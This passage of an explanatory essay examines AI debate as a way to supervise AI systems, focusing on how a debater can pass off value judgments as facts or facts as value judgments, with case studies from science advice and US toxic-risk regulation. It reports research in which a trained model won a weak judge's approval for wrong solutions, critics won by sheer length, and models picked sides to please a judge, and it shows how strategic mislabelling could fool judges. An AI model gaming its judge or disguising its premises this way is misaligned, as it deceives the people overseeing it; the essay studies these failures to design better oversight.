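# How AI debaters can pass off value judgments as facts, and facts as value judgments

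## AI debate and the two ways to mislabel a premise

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot easily answer. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems. The winner of each debate receives a reward, so over many debates the training strengthens whatever habits of argument win.

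On a purely factual question, such as whether a computer program contains an error, the judge only has to work out which side has the facts right. Questions of policy and ethics are harder because the answers depend partly on evidence and partly on what people value. On these questions, a debater can mislead the judge without getting any facts wrong, by presenting a value judgment as a scientific finding or dismissing an inconvenient finding as a value judgment.

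### How a debate runs

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then the judge decides who won. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge that the winner is the one "who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so each has a reason to look for flaws in the other's case. In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may even agree. Many later experiments assign each debater an answer to defend, so on a question with one right answer, one of them has to defend a wrong answer.

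The 2018 paper illustrates the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may never have thought about passports, but only needs to follow each objection and see whether the other side can answer it. The debaters do not have to work through beaches, prices and temperatures either. Strong players will each pick the line of argument most likely to win, so Irving and colleagues treat the result of that one line as evidence about all the unexplored lines.

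AI debate rests on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. If that is true, a debater trained to win will learn to tell the truth, because nothing else beats a good opponent. Irving and colleagues call this an empirical question, and the answer could vary by setting.

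They also put the idea in mathematical form. Let H stand for the judge, so that H(q, x, y) = 1 when the judge has read the question q, Alice's statement x and Bob's reply y, and sides with Alice. Alice has a winning statement if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if there is some x that convinces the judge whatever y Bob answers. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. With enough turns, and perfect play, a judge who can carry out only quick checks could decide any problem in a very large class that computer scientists call PSPACE. The same judge, looking at one proposed answer with no opponent to attack it, could decide only the problems in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe to be smaller.

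Everything in the formula depends on H, however. The judge can settle the last step by arithmetic if the question is whether a number is prime. But if the question is whether a city should ban cars from its centre, H includes the judge's own view of what matters, and the debaters will tailor their arguments to that view.

In the first experiment, two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of the image, but neither debater could lie about those pixels. When the pixels were picked at random, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters committed to their answers and then took turns choosing the pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a call for experiments with human debaters and judges, says that the judge in any debate must be able to check some facts, since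 nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin flip that only the debaters have seen.

### Where the research stands in 2026

Most experiments have used questions with a known right answer, and the results are encouraging for human judges and mixed for AI ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Reading a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but hearing a single AI adviser argue for one answer did not help. Weaker AI judges showed no comparable improvement in most settings and sometimes got worse. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that, on programming and logic problems, an AI critic helped an AI judge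 in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them.

Training by debate has now worked as well, at least in mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a weaker model as its judge. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to win the judge's approval for wrong solutions. When a critic argued against the model, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The researchers had to cap the length of the critic's speeches, though, because in early runs the critic won almost every time by writing at length. Such tricks also work on people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) rewrote one side's speeches in debates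 about detective stories to use needless jargon, fallacies, extra length or an early anchoring claim. Among 369 readers, these devices together moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

Value questions have had far less attention. Kenton and colleagues list "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks that most need a method like debate, but they tested it on mathematics. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe because debate trained it to be honest, but it restricts the argument to technical research questions and excludes any that involve value judgements. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own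 Beliefs*, staged debates on 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions. They described a judge whose outlook clashed with the models' earlier answers, then let the models choose a side, and the models tended to choose the one that would suit the judge. Because the questions had no right answers to compare against, the researchers could count wins but not how often the judge decided correctly. Irving and colleagues had already remarked in the 2018 proposal that one can believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it would talk people out of a mistaken moral sentiment.

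### Factual, value and mixed premises

A premise is a statement that an argument relies on to reach its conclusion. A factual premise, such as "this pipe contains lead", is one that evidence could in principle show to be true or false, whatever one values. A value premise, such as "children's health should come before the price of new pipes", is about what is good, acceptable, fair or worth its downsides, so evidence alone cannot settle it. A mixed premise combines a factual claim with a value claim. For example, "this water is safe" means that the water does a certain amount of harm, perhaps none, and that this amount is acceptable.

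*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), a study of persuasion, draws much the same line in its instructions for annotating arguments. It separates claims about how the world is from judgments of good and bad, and puts claims about what should be done in a third class, propositions of policy. One of its examples of a factual claim is that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. The comparison matters because, once people agree on which injuries to count, crash records can show which kind of driver causes fewer. Without the comparison, "self-driving cars are safe" is a mixed claim, because somebody has to decide how many injuries are acceptable.

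The definition includes "in principle" because some factual premises can't be checked yet. A forecast of what a new tax will do to employment in ten years will turn out true or false regardless of anyone's values, so it is a factual premise even if people dispute it fiercely. Much real disagreement is about premises like this. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed hundreds of expert conversations about the risks of AI and found that the opposing sides disagreed about forecasts and causes and, when the subject was AI companionship, about definitions and values. They seldom disagreed about current facts. A judge who assumes that a question is about values because experts disagree will therefore often be wrong.

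Wording is also a poor guide to whether a claim is factual or a value judgment. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* mentions "rain is good for plants" and "many people dislike rain" as statements that an AI system might learn to make. The first contains the word "good" and the second reports a feeling, but a gardener could test the first and a pollster could test the second. What people value is a fact about them, but whether they are right to value it, and whether the majority's wishes should decide the matter, are value questions that polling can't settle.

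Many premises in real debates mix facts with values, but we can often separate the two well enough to see which part the sides are disputing, even if some critics are right that the separation is never clean. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) describes a prototype AI system instructed to try this by distinguishing disputes about whether X causes Y from conflicts over which moral commitments should take priority.

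### Why a policy argument needs a value premise

Suppose a debater argues that the council should lower the speed limit on a certain road because doing so would prevent two deaths a year. An opponent can agree that it would prevent those deaths and still reject the conclusion without contradiction, for instance because they think preventing them doesn't justify the delay to drivers. The argument is missing a premise that connects the prevented deaths to what the council should do.

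Adding more facts will not make the conclusion follow. The debater might add that each driver would lose only four minutes a day, or that most residents support the change, and the opponent could accept both and still reject the conclusion. The argument also needs a value premise, such as "preventing two deaths a year is worth four minutes of every driver's day". David Hume made the general point in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he complained that writers on morals move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. Logicians have since constructed odd exceptions. For example, "the road is wet" entails "either the road is wet or the council should lower the limit", but conclusions like this give nobody a reason to act.

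The value premise, "Lives matter more than minutes," also gives the council no reason to act unless a lower limit would save lives. A policy argument needs both a factual premise and a value premise, and an opponent may attack either one.

On some questions, no one can call the judge's answer correct without a value premise. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model debate mathematically and score each debate by its error, the distance between the winning answer and the true one. They would like debate to handle the question of which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial, but they place it among the questions on which a compelling lie might defeat the correct answer. For the question of which restaurant to visit, they suggest measuring the error by how dissatisfied the diner would be. The immigration question has no such measure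 until the debate's designer decides whose benefit counts and how to weigh, say, local wages against the safety of refugees.

### Mislabelling in both directions

A debater mislabels a premise by presenting a value premise as factual, or a factual premise as a value judgment. If a value premise is presented as factual, the judge is likely to think the evidence has already settled a question on which the judge was entitled to a view. If a factual premise is presented as a value judgment, the judge is likely to treat the question as a matter of taste and may put aside evidence that bears on it. Human experts present value premises as factual often enough that the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. coined the term "stealth issue advocacy" for pressing a political agenda while claiming to speak only about science.

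An invented case shows both directions at work. A chemical in a town's drinking water causes cancer. Each microgram per litre adds 2 in a million to the risk that a person who drinks the water for life will develop the disease. The town has to set a limit, and two debaters argue over what it should be. The arithmetic is a single division:

limit = accepted lifetime risk ÷ added risk per microgram per litre

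| Lifetime risk the town accepts | Resulting limit (micrograms per litre) | Extra cancers per million people who drink at the limit for life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 0.5 | 1 |

The first debater, arguing for the stricter limit, says, "Science shows the safe level is 0.5." This labels a mixed premise as entirely factual. The factual part is true. Research has established that the added risk is 2 in a million per microgram, so water at 0.5 micrograms adds a risk of 1 in a million. But the claim also assumes that 1 in a million is the most risk the town should accept, which no study of the chemical could establish. If the accepted risk were 1 in 100,000 instead, the "safe level" would rise tenfold, to 5 micrograms, with no change in the science.

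The second debater, who wants the limit at 5, answers that how many cancers the water causes "depends on how cautious you are". This is the opposite mistake, because it labels a factual premise as a value one. The number of cancers depends on the chemical, its concentration and how many people drink the water. At 5 micrograms per litre, it is about ten for every million people over their lifetimes, however cautious they are. Whether nine more cancers in a million people are too many to accept for cheaper water does depend on caution. The mislabelling may lead the judge to think that the number of cancers is also a matter of opinion.

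Although the second debater's statement is false, a fair judge should look for the true one close to it, that values can affect which estimate of a risk an official uses. Real estimates of risk are uncertain. If studies could only place the added risk between 0.5 and 2 in a million per microgram, a cautious official might use the higher figure to protect health. That choice would reflect a value premise about which mistake is worse. If the official accepted a risk of 1 in 100,000, the higher figure would give a limit of 5 micrograms and the lower figure a limit of 20. But the water would cause the same number of cancers whichever estimate the official picked.

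If the debaters label their premises honestly, they have much less to disagree about. Both can accept the risk per microgram and the table that follows from it. They may still disagree about whether to accept one extra cancer per million people or ten, given what it costs to clean the water, and that is for the town to decide.

### Lies, open advocacy and honest mistakes

Mislabelling a premise differs from lying about a fact because checking the facts does not expose it. If the first debater had falsely said that each microgram adds a risk of 20 in a million, the opponent could have pointed to the studies and the judge could have looked the number up. Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of their simplest model because lying does not help a debater when the opponent can expose the lie and the judge can test and penalise it. If the debater says "Science shows the safe level is 0.5", the judge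 can look up the risk per microgram and find that the debater had it right, but no measurement of the water would show that the accepted risk did not come from science. The debater has misstated what kind of support the premise has, and the judge must examine the argument to find that out.

Openly arguing for a value is not mislabelling either. The first debater could have said that nobody can avoid drinking tap water, that people should not have to bear a risk above 1 in a million from something they cannot avoid, and that the limit should therefore be 0.5. This advocacy may be forceful or one-sided, but the judge can still reject the value premise and keep the facts. A rule that punished debaters for bringing up values at all would be bad, because neither side could argue for any limit without a value premise.

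It is harder to tell strategic mislabelling, which a debater does because it helps to win, from an honest mistake. People often mix up facts and values unintentionally, and a language model that learned from their writing may do the same. The usual test for lying is belief. Carro and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that a liar must believe the claim is false, so defending a wrong answer is not always lying. This test is hard to apply to an AI debater's labels, because training can produce a strategy without any intention behind it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* notes that a system which learns from human judgments might have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people rate highly. If judges reward "science shows" more often than "I think we should accept", training will make the first phrase more common, whatever the system believes.

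How the debater behaves across debates is better evidence. A designer can give the same model the same facts twice and change only the answer it has to defend. A model that is confused about accepted risk should mislabel it in much the same way on both sides. If the model instead calls the threshold a scientific finding when defending 0.5 and a mere value choice when attacking 0.5, confusion no longer explains the label, because it changes with the assigned side.

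## Scientific advisers who advocate without saying so

Roger Pielke describes stealth issue advocacy among scientists in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He argues that scientists can choose how they take part in politics, and that some of them hide their choice, occasionally even from themselves.

### Four roles for an adviser

Pielke distinguishes four roles. His book illustrates them with a visitor who asks a local where to eat, an example Sheila Jasanoff retells in a review for American Scientist (2008). A pure scientist explains only what makes a healthy diet. A science arbiter answers the visitor's questions, like a hotel concierge. An issue advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant. An honest broker describes every restaurant in town and lets the visitor choose. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, a later introduction to the scheme, Pielke compares honest brokers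 to travel websites, which "tell us what we could do, not what we should do".

An adviser's proper role depends on whether the people concerned agree about values and on how uncertain the outcomes are. If everyone in the town with the contaminated water agrees on how much cancer risk to accept, and the studies are solid, a toxicologist can act as a science arbiter and report what the limit should be. If the town is divided over the risk, the toxicologist can still report how dangerous the chemical is, but cannot name a limit without taking a side. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* (Dotson, 2022) explains that Pielke leaves scientists two options when values are in dispute and uncertainty is high. They can argue openly for one policy or, as honest brokers, lay out several. An honest broker would give the town the table with both limits.

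Pielke illustrates the contrast with a thought experiment. About fifty people are sitting in an auditorium when someone shouts that a tornado is coming, and they must decide whether to shelter in the basement. They all want to survive, so they need to know where the tornado is heading, when it will arrive and how strong it is. Then the same people have to decide whether to permit abortion in their community. No amount of new knowledge would bring the two sides to agree. *The Honest Broker* also warns that more research often increases uncertainty.

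The tornado decision rests on a value premise, that staying alive is worth some time in the basement. Nobody disputes this premise, so nobody states it, and the facts alone appear to settle the matter. An adviser can make a contested question look like the tornado decision by leaving out its value premise, as if everyone shared it. A debater who announces that "science shows the safe level is 0.5" is doing this.

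According to Pielke's list of contrasts, reproduced in Pannell Discussions' *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007), people facing a tornado want a comprehensive analysis to compare their options, while people in the abortion dispute want a selective one to justify a position they already hold. The judge of an AI debate receives selective analysis even when the question resembles the tornado, because each debater has its answer before it looks for evidence.

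### Why Pielke prefers open advocacy

A stealth issue advocate works to narrow the choice to one policy while posing as a pure scientist or a science arbiter. The pose helps because many people believe in what Pielke calls the linear model, the idea that the right policy follows once everyone agrees on the facts. The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*, a review of his book, notes that the model holds only when the options are few and people broadly share the same values. Dotson observes that where people believe it anyway, they compete politically for the right to speak for science. Regulators seek the same authority when they exaggerate how much science contributed to a policy choice, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls the science charade.

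Pielke considers advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he objects to hiding it. In *Stealth Issue Advocacy* (2010), he briefly argues that people who notice hidden advocacy come to see scientific advice as mere politics and lose sight of what science can offer them. Hidden advocacy also distorts the debate. If an adviser says that the science requires a limit of 0.5, a resident who would accept more risk can object only by attacking the science. The town then argues about toxicology when its real disagreement is about risk and money.

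Pielke's example in the 2010 piece is Jane Lubchenco, then head of NOAA, the US government's weather and oceans agency. Lubchenco told reporters that climate change was already happening in people's back yards and that there was a well-orchestrated effort to confuse the public. She added that she saw the agency's role as informing people, not trying to convince them of something. Pielke responded that she obviously did want to convince people and should admit it.

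This is a weak example by Pielke's own definition. The remarks he quotes make a factual claim, that the climate is changing, and recommend no policy. A doctor who tries to convince a patient that a bone is broken is not yet arguing for an operation. If Lubchenco had said that melting sea ice proves Congress must cap emissions, she would have been hiding a value premise. A judge who treated her actual remarks as politics would be mistaking a factual premise for a value judgment.

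In an essay, the fisheries scientist Robert Lackey defines "normative science" as scientific information with an unstated policy preference built into it. He criticizes the phrase "ecosystem health" on these grounds. To most people healthy means good, so a river that scientists call unhealthy seems to need treatment. Scientists can estimate how removing a dam would affect the salmon, but they can't measure whether more salmon would be worth the lost electricity, irrigation and flood protection. Calling the river "unhealthy" implies that they have. Lackey objects to "degradation" and "improvement" for the same reason, and he counts such words as stealth advocacy even when the scientist doesn't intend to advocate.

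That goes too far, as one of his readers pointed out. Clearing the forest above a salmon stream does degrade the stream for salmon, and a biologist can test whether it has. The problem arises when the standard isn't stated. Another reader asked whether "restoring" the San Francisco Bay Delta would mean returning it to 1948, when the rivers were full of sediment from gold mining, or to some earlier time when it was a series of lakes. A judge can likewise ask a debater who uses words like these what standard they have in mind. If the debater answers "degraded for salmon", the judge can check that factual claim and consider separately whether salmon should be the standard.

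### Whether anyone can be an honest broker

Pielke's critics doubt that anybody can lay out the options without bringing values in. Jasanoff argues that values already shape how scientists collect and organise information, before they advise anyone. The climate scientist Simon Donner gives an example in *Finding the balance between science and values in public engagement*. Donner had called Pielke's newspaper article on hurricanes misleading, and after some argument Pielke pleaded "guilty" to having left most aspects of storm preparation out of 700 words. Donner agrees that nobody could have fitted everything in, but Pielke still had to judge which findings to mention, and an honest broker is supposed to avoid such judgments.

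Pielke can reply that an adviser can have values and still fill the role. In his introduction to the scheme, he writes that what matters is a commitment to clarifying what the decision maker could do. A list of five restaurants that omits a sixth still leaves the visitor freer than a single recommendation does. This answers the charge that brokering is impossible, but somebody has to check the list, because a dishonest broker could include one decent restaurant and four terrible ones.

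Jasanoff also denies that more options are always better. In Britain, the Warnock Commission's 1984 report on embryo research drew a line at 14 days, allowing regulated experiments before it and none after. Jasanoff credits the line with making a bitter conflict manageable. A committee can draw such a line openly if it presents it as a settlement people can live with, but it would be mislabelling the line if it said that biology had discovered it.

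In *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the political scientist Bruce Smith calls the honest broker, a person with no interests, agenda or prior values, "a unicorn". Pielke largely concedes this about individuals. He thinks it is very hard for one person to be an honest broker or even a science arbiter, and recommends leaving both jobs to committees. Smith replies that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which Pielke accuses of stealth advocacy, is just the kind of broad committee Pielke recommends. A committee whose members disagree can catch one member's hidden assumption, but it will probably miss an assumption they all share.

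Critics have applied Pielke's term to Pielke himself. In 2014 he wrote an article on the cost of natural disasters for FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's news site. It ended: "Increased property losses, it turns out, are a price worth paying." Silver later wrote that the closing paragraph contained an implicit policy recommendation, and the pseudonymous blogger Rabett (2014) concluded in *Stealth Issue Advocate Pielke* that Pielke had met his own definition. The charge has some force, because whether a loss is worth bearing is a value judgment, and "it turns out" presents it as a finding. But the sentence is in plain view, and any reader can disagree with it.

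Pielke had already answered a similar challenge in the comments under *More on Real Climate as Honest Broker* (Pielke 2005). He said that he and his colleagues were clearly advocates on a number of subjects, including a wider debate about climate policy, and that advocates and brokers differ by degree. That is a fair general admission, but a reader of the 2014 article could not use it to identify which sentences were advocacy.

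The 2005 post criticised RealClimate, a blog by working climate scientists, for claiming to be an honest broker. Pielke granted that one of its founders, Michael Mann, had mostly kept to the science in a magazine interview. But he maintained that Mann was still taking sides, because the two political camps were conducting their dispute through the science. A climate scientist wrote to him that, by this reasoning, scientists were either fools who did not know their own motives or knaves who concealed them. Pielke called the response fair but insisted that scientists who enter public debate cannot hide behind the science.

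The climate scientist has the stronger argument. If an accurate statement counted as advocacy whenever it helped one side, nobody could state a relevant fact in a policy dispute without advocating. The rule would be useless in an AI debate, because debaters choose every fact to help their side. The judge needs a narrower test, which is whether the argument depends on a value premise that the speaker has left out or presented as a finding.

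### What scientists lose by disclosing their values

One remedy is for advisers to declare their values. One of Lackey's readers, a lawyer who had spent 25 years as a fisheries biologist, recommended this but warned that unscrupulous opponents can exploit an adviser who is the only one to declare them. Two sets of experiments have tested whether disclosing values reduces a scientist's credibility.

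Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, showed 494 Americans versions of the last slide of a talk by an invented scientist, Dr Riley Spence, about bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastics. Some versions said that economic growth should be a top national priority, some said the same of public health, and some mentioned no values. Each version then concluded either that BPA harms people or that it does not. Readers rated Spence from 1 to 7 on qualities such as honesty and competence. Naming economic growth lowered the rating by 0.75 points, and naming public health lowered it by 0.31, compared with mentioning no values.

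Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, repeated this experiment with 988 people and a similar scale. They also reanalysed the 2017 data by their own method so the results could be compared. The brackets in the table give 95% confidence intervals, which show how precise each estimate is.

| Change in Spence's rating, in points | 2017 data | 2022 replication |
|---|---|---|
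| Spence discloses a value | −0.52 (−0.78 to −0.26) | −0.12 (−0.28 to 0.04) |
| Spence concludes that BPA does not cause harm, rather than that it does | −1.1 (−1.3 to −0.82) | −1.0 (−1.1 to −0.84) |

Disclosure lowered Spence's rating by about half a point in the first study, but its effect in the replication was too small to distinguish from zero. Hicks and Lobato suggest that the COVID-19 pandemic may have accustomed people to scientists who talk about protecting health. The replication is larger and deserves more weight, but liberals outnumbered conservatives in it by more than two to one, and both studies concern a single chemical that few people argue about. In both, Spence's conclusion affected ratings more than the disclosure did. Readers in the replication also rated Spence 0.65 points higher for putting public health first than for putting economic growth first.

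Elliott and colleagues found no group of readers who trusted Spence more for disclosing a value, even when they shared it. Readers who favoured public health trusted Spence 0.92 points less, on a separate scale, when Spence named public health as a priority and then found that BPA was harmful. Their trust did not fall reliably when Spence named the same priority and found no harm. These readers seem to have suspected that the value had led Spence to conclude that BPA was harmful.

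Displays of political allegiance can damage a scientist's credibility more. In *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024), 1,700 Americans rated invented academics with different political posts on Twitter. They found strongly Republican academics 39% less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic academics 11% less. Activism had smaller effects in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026). In the first of its two experiments, 491 people judged a climate scientist who attended rallies slightly less competent than one who gave public lectures, but found the two equally persuasive. These results are only a rough guide to how much credibility scientists lose by declaring a value premise, because such a declaration shows what their argument depends on rather than which political camp they belong to.

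In the BPA experiments, nobody exposed the version of Spence who kept quiet about values. The results therefore show how much trust a scientist loses by disclosing values when hiding them carries no risk. They don't test Pielke's claim that people lose faith in scientific advice once they notice hidden advocacy. In a debate, an opponent has a strong incentive to point out the concealment.

### Debaters are advocates by assignment

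An AI debater is assigned to be an issue advocate, so the judge should object only when it conceals its advocacy, for example when a debater arguing for 0.5 speaks as though it were a science arbiter reporting a result. Disclosing values may reduce trust in a debater less than in Dr Spence, since readers probably expect a scientist to be impartial and a judge expects a debater to take a side. A second experiment by Elliott and colleagues, with 482 people, gives this some support. In that experiment, Spence openly recommended a policy, and naming public health as a priority had no reliable effect on trust, though naming economic growth still lowered it. The participants were people judging a human scientist, however, and an AI judge might react differently.

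In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had five AI systems debate 60 topics from Chinese debating competitions and compared these debates with human ones on the same topics. Using a standard list of ten broad values, such as security and tradition, they found that the AI debates drew on at least as many values as the human debates, and that each AI speech drew on a wider range of them. Speakers seldom name the values they appeal to, so a judge may have to find several unstated value premises in a single speech. Li and colleagues did not examine whether the debaters passed any of these values off as facts.

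Human advocates risk their reputations if they are careless, a risk that an AI debater may not face. Smith recalls asking two senior congressional staff members, one from each party, where they would turn first for scientific advice. Both chose their favourite lobbyist, explaining that lobbyists who give inaccurate information ruin their reputations. This is only an anecdote, but it describes open advocates who deal with the same audience many times and can be held to account. A debater that meets a judge once has no reputation to lose, unless the designer records its conduct and makes its reward depend partly on that record.

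Debaters also don't do the honest broker's job of laying out the options. Pielke remarks that a political system can sometimes do without brokers, when its advocacy groups between them cover the available choices, but two debaters cover only two. If one defends a limit of 0.5 and the other a limit of 5, neither has a reason to mention a limit of 2, or free filters for households with infants, unless doing so would help it win. The judge has to ask what else the town could do, or the designer has to add a third system to list the options. That job is broader than a referee's, which is to get both sides to agree on the testable factual claims in dispute. Donner's objection applies to the third system too, because it must decide which options deserve a mention. Several systems could check one another's lists, as Pielke hopes the members of a committee will, but copies of a single model are likely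 to overlook the same things.

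## Regulators who pass policy off as science, and science off as policy

A government agency that sets a legal limit for a toxic substance must choose a number, even when people disagree about how much risk to accept. In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, Wagner (1995) argues that US agencies habitually exaggerate how much science determined the number, because this spares them from answering for their policy choices. Most of her evidence concerns the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and comes from other scholars' accounts of its decisions.

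### Questions that research can pose but not settle

The town with the contaminated water knew how much each microgram of the chemical added to the risk of cancer, so it only had to decide how much risk to accept. Real agencies seldom know this. They usually have to work out what low doses do to people from studies of laboratory animals that received high doses.

In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions "which can be asked of science and yet which cannot be answered by science". All research leaves some uncertainty, but scientists cannot even run the experiments that would answer these questions. They cannot ethically feed people a suspected carcinogen, and testing it on animals at realistic doses would take too many animals. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to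 feed it to three million animals for up to two years and compare them with three million others.

Wagner takes the example of formaldehyde in drinking water. Suppose an agency has already decided to accept a cancer risk of one in a million. To find the concentration that poses this risk, it has to take at least six steps.

| Step | Can research settle it? |
|---|---|
| Count all tumours in the test animals, or only malignant ones? | No |
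| How many tumours did the high doses cause? | Yes |
| Which curve should predict the effect of low doses from that of high doses? | No |
| How much more sensitive are people than the animals? (Officials often assume 100 times.) | No |
| How much water does an adult drink in a day? | Yes |
| How much of the chemical does the body absorb? | Partly: research offers several plausible models |

These choices can greatly change the estimated risk. Several curves may fit the high-dose results equally well and then diverge at low doses. For the sweetener saccharin, estimates for the same exposure ran from one death per billion people to 1,200 cancers per million, depending on the curve. For the solvent perchloroethylene, analysts tried two answers to each of three such questions, and their highest risk estimate was 35,000 times their lowest. Two officials who agreed on how much risk to accept could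 therefore set very different limits.

Wagner calls the choices at these steps "policy", but she uses the word for almost any decision that does not rest on experiments, including guesses and hunches. A value premise is narrower. What a low dose of formaldehyde does to people is a question of fact, as Weinberg said of trans-scientific questions in general. As with the town's water, values affect only which estimate an official acts on. An agency can therefore mislabel the step either by presenting its chosen curve as a finding or by treating the curve's shape as purely a policy choice.

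### Three kinds of charade

Wagner sorts charades by what the officials know and when they choose the policy. In an unintentional charade, managers mistake the whole task for a technical one and hand it to the agency's scientists. A cautious scientist may then keep researching a question that no experiment can settle, so the agency never sets the limit. A bolder scientist answers the question with a personal view of how careful to be and reports the result as science.

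EPA's 1978 work on lead is one of her examples. The agency had to say how much lead in the blood was safe, and levels from 30 to 38 micrograms per decilitre were equally plausible. It chose 30 and cited "sound principles of preventive medicine". The political scientist Shep Melnick concluded that 30 appealed partly because it was a round number, 25% below the threshold scientists had previously recognised. EPA did admit in its proposal that a related decision, how much of the lead problem to tackle by controlling air pollution, was a policy choice. That admission suggests that its handling of the blood-lead level was more careless than deceptive.

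In an intentional charade, senior officials notice the gaps in the science late, often when they learn what a draft limit would cost. They choose among the defensible limits on political grounds and then publish the choice as science. The main example is the 1979 ozone standard.

In a premeditated charade, officials choose a policy first and then look for science to support it. In February 1982 EPA announced that it would not regulate formaldehyde, which was then used in products worth about 8% of US output. John Todhunter, the official responsible, defended the decision in a 16-page memo and insisted that assessing the risk was a scientific matter. But EPA had dropped formaldehyde from its priorities seven months before the memo. Todhunter also told Congress that when he arrived at the agency, he learned that it planned only a two-year study of exposure. Roy Albert, who headed EPA's scientific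 advisers on cancer risk, testified that the science "was clearly tailored to fit the decision". In 1984, under a new head, EPA reversed itself, although studies in the meantime had if anything weakened the case for regulating. Politics probably influenced the reversal as much as it had the original decision.

The formaldehyde case shows how outsiders can recognise a charade without knowing anyone's motives. EPA reversed its conclusion when its leadership changed, though the evidence had hardly changed, and both times it said that the science determined the conclusion. The policy scholar Mark Rushefsky found the same pattern in official guidelines on cancer risk between 1976 and 1984. They shifted predictably from one administration to the next, and each version looked purely scientific. A designer can make the same comparison under controlled conditions by having an AI debater defend both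 sides of a question.

### The 1979 ozone standard

Ground-level ozone is a major ingredient of smog. The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, required EPA to set a national ozone limit that protected public health with "an adequate margin of safety". The limit was 0.08 parts per million when EPA began revising it in the late 1970s.

EPA's own scientists could not agree on a number, and the evidence was consistent with any limit from 0.08 to 0.25. Figures from a White House council on wages and prices showed that, at about 0.16, the costs of further control rose and the benefits fell sharply. David Hawkins, a senior EPA official who had come from an environmental group, insisted that nothing justified relaxing the existing limit. In 1978 EPA proposed 0.10 and conceded in the proposal that any choice below 0.15, the level at which harm was virtually certain, was "necessarily subjective".

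Less than seven months later the agency settled on 0.12. Its head, Douglas Costle, had met White House officials repeatedly and had reportedly postponed a press conference to look at more economic data. None of this appeared in the published explanation. EPA gave about fifteen pages of scientific justification and then acknowledged, once, that no collection of facts or medical evidence pointed to an undisputed number, so Costle had to exercise "informed scientific judgment". It devoted four sentences near the end to economic effects and declared that the law did not allow it to consider cost.

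Costle was franker in a 1981 interview, where he called the choice of number "a value judgment". He said any number he picked would have been a political loser, because anyone could argue that he might as easily have picked another.

Industry and environmental groups both sued, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the standard. The judges found that EPA had considered all the relevant studies and had used informed judgment rationally. The environmental groups had complained about the White House's involvement, but the court refused to consider the complaint because the groups had not first raised it with EPA.

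Research shaped the ozone standard more than Costle's remark implies. EPA had evidence of harm at 0.15, so a limit of 0.12 left some margin and a limit of 0.20 would have left none. The phrase "informed scientific judgment" covered both the factual premise that ozone caused harm at 0.15 and the value premise about how large the margin should be. EPA also had a legal motive for its silence. In 1980 the same court confirmed that the agency could not weigh costs when setting such limits, so a candid explanation would have invited the judges to strike the limit down.

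A careful reader could have caught part of the charade from the published text, because the admission that the facts did not determine a number was on the fifteenth page. But nobody could have learned from the text that cost had influenced the choice. Outsiders knew that the White House had been involved, and two leading senators voiced concern about it at a 1979 hearing, but the behind-the-scenes accounts of how Costle reached 0.12 come from scholars who studied the decision later. Wagner notes that ozone is the best-documented decision of its kind, and suggests that other cases may look less vivid only because so few scholars have investigated them from the inside, though it may also be that less happened in them.

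### Why she calls the charade rational

Wagner argues that no self-interested official would expose the policy choices in a standard, because officials lose by admitting these choices and gain by presenting them as science. The strongest incentive to present policy as science comes from the courts, which can overturn an agency's rules.

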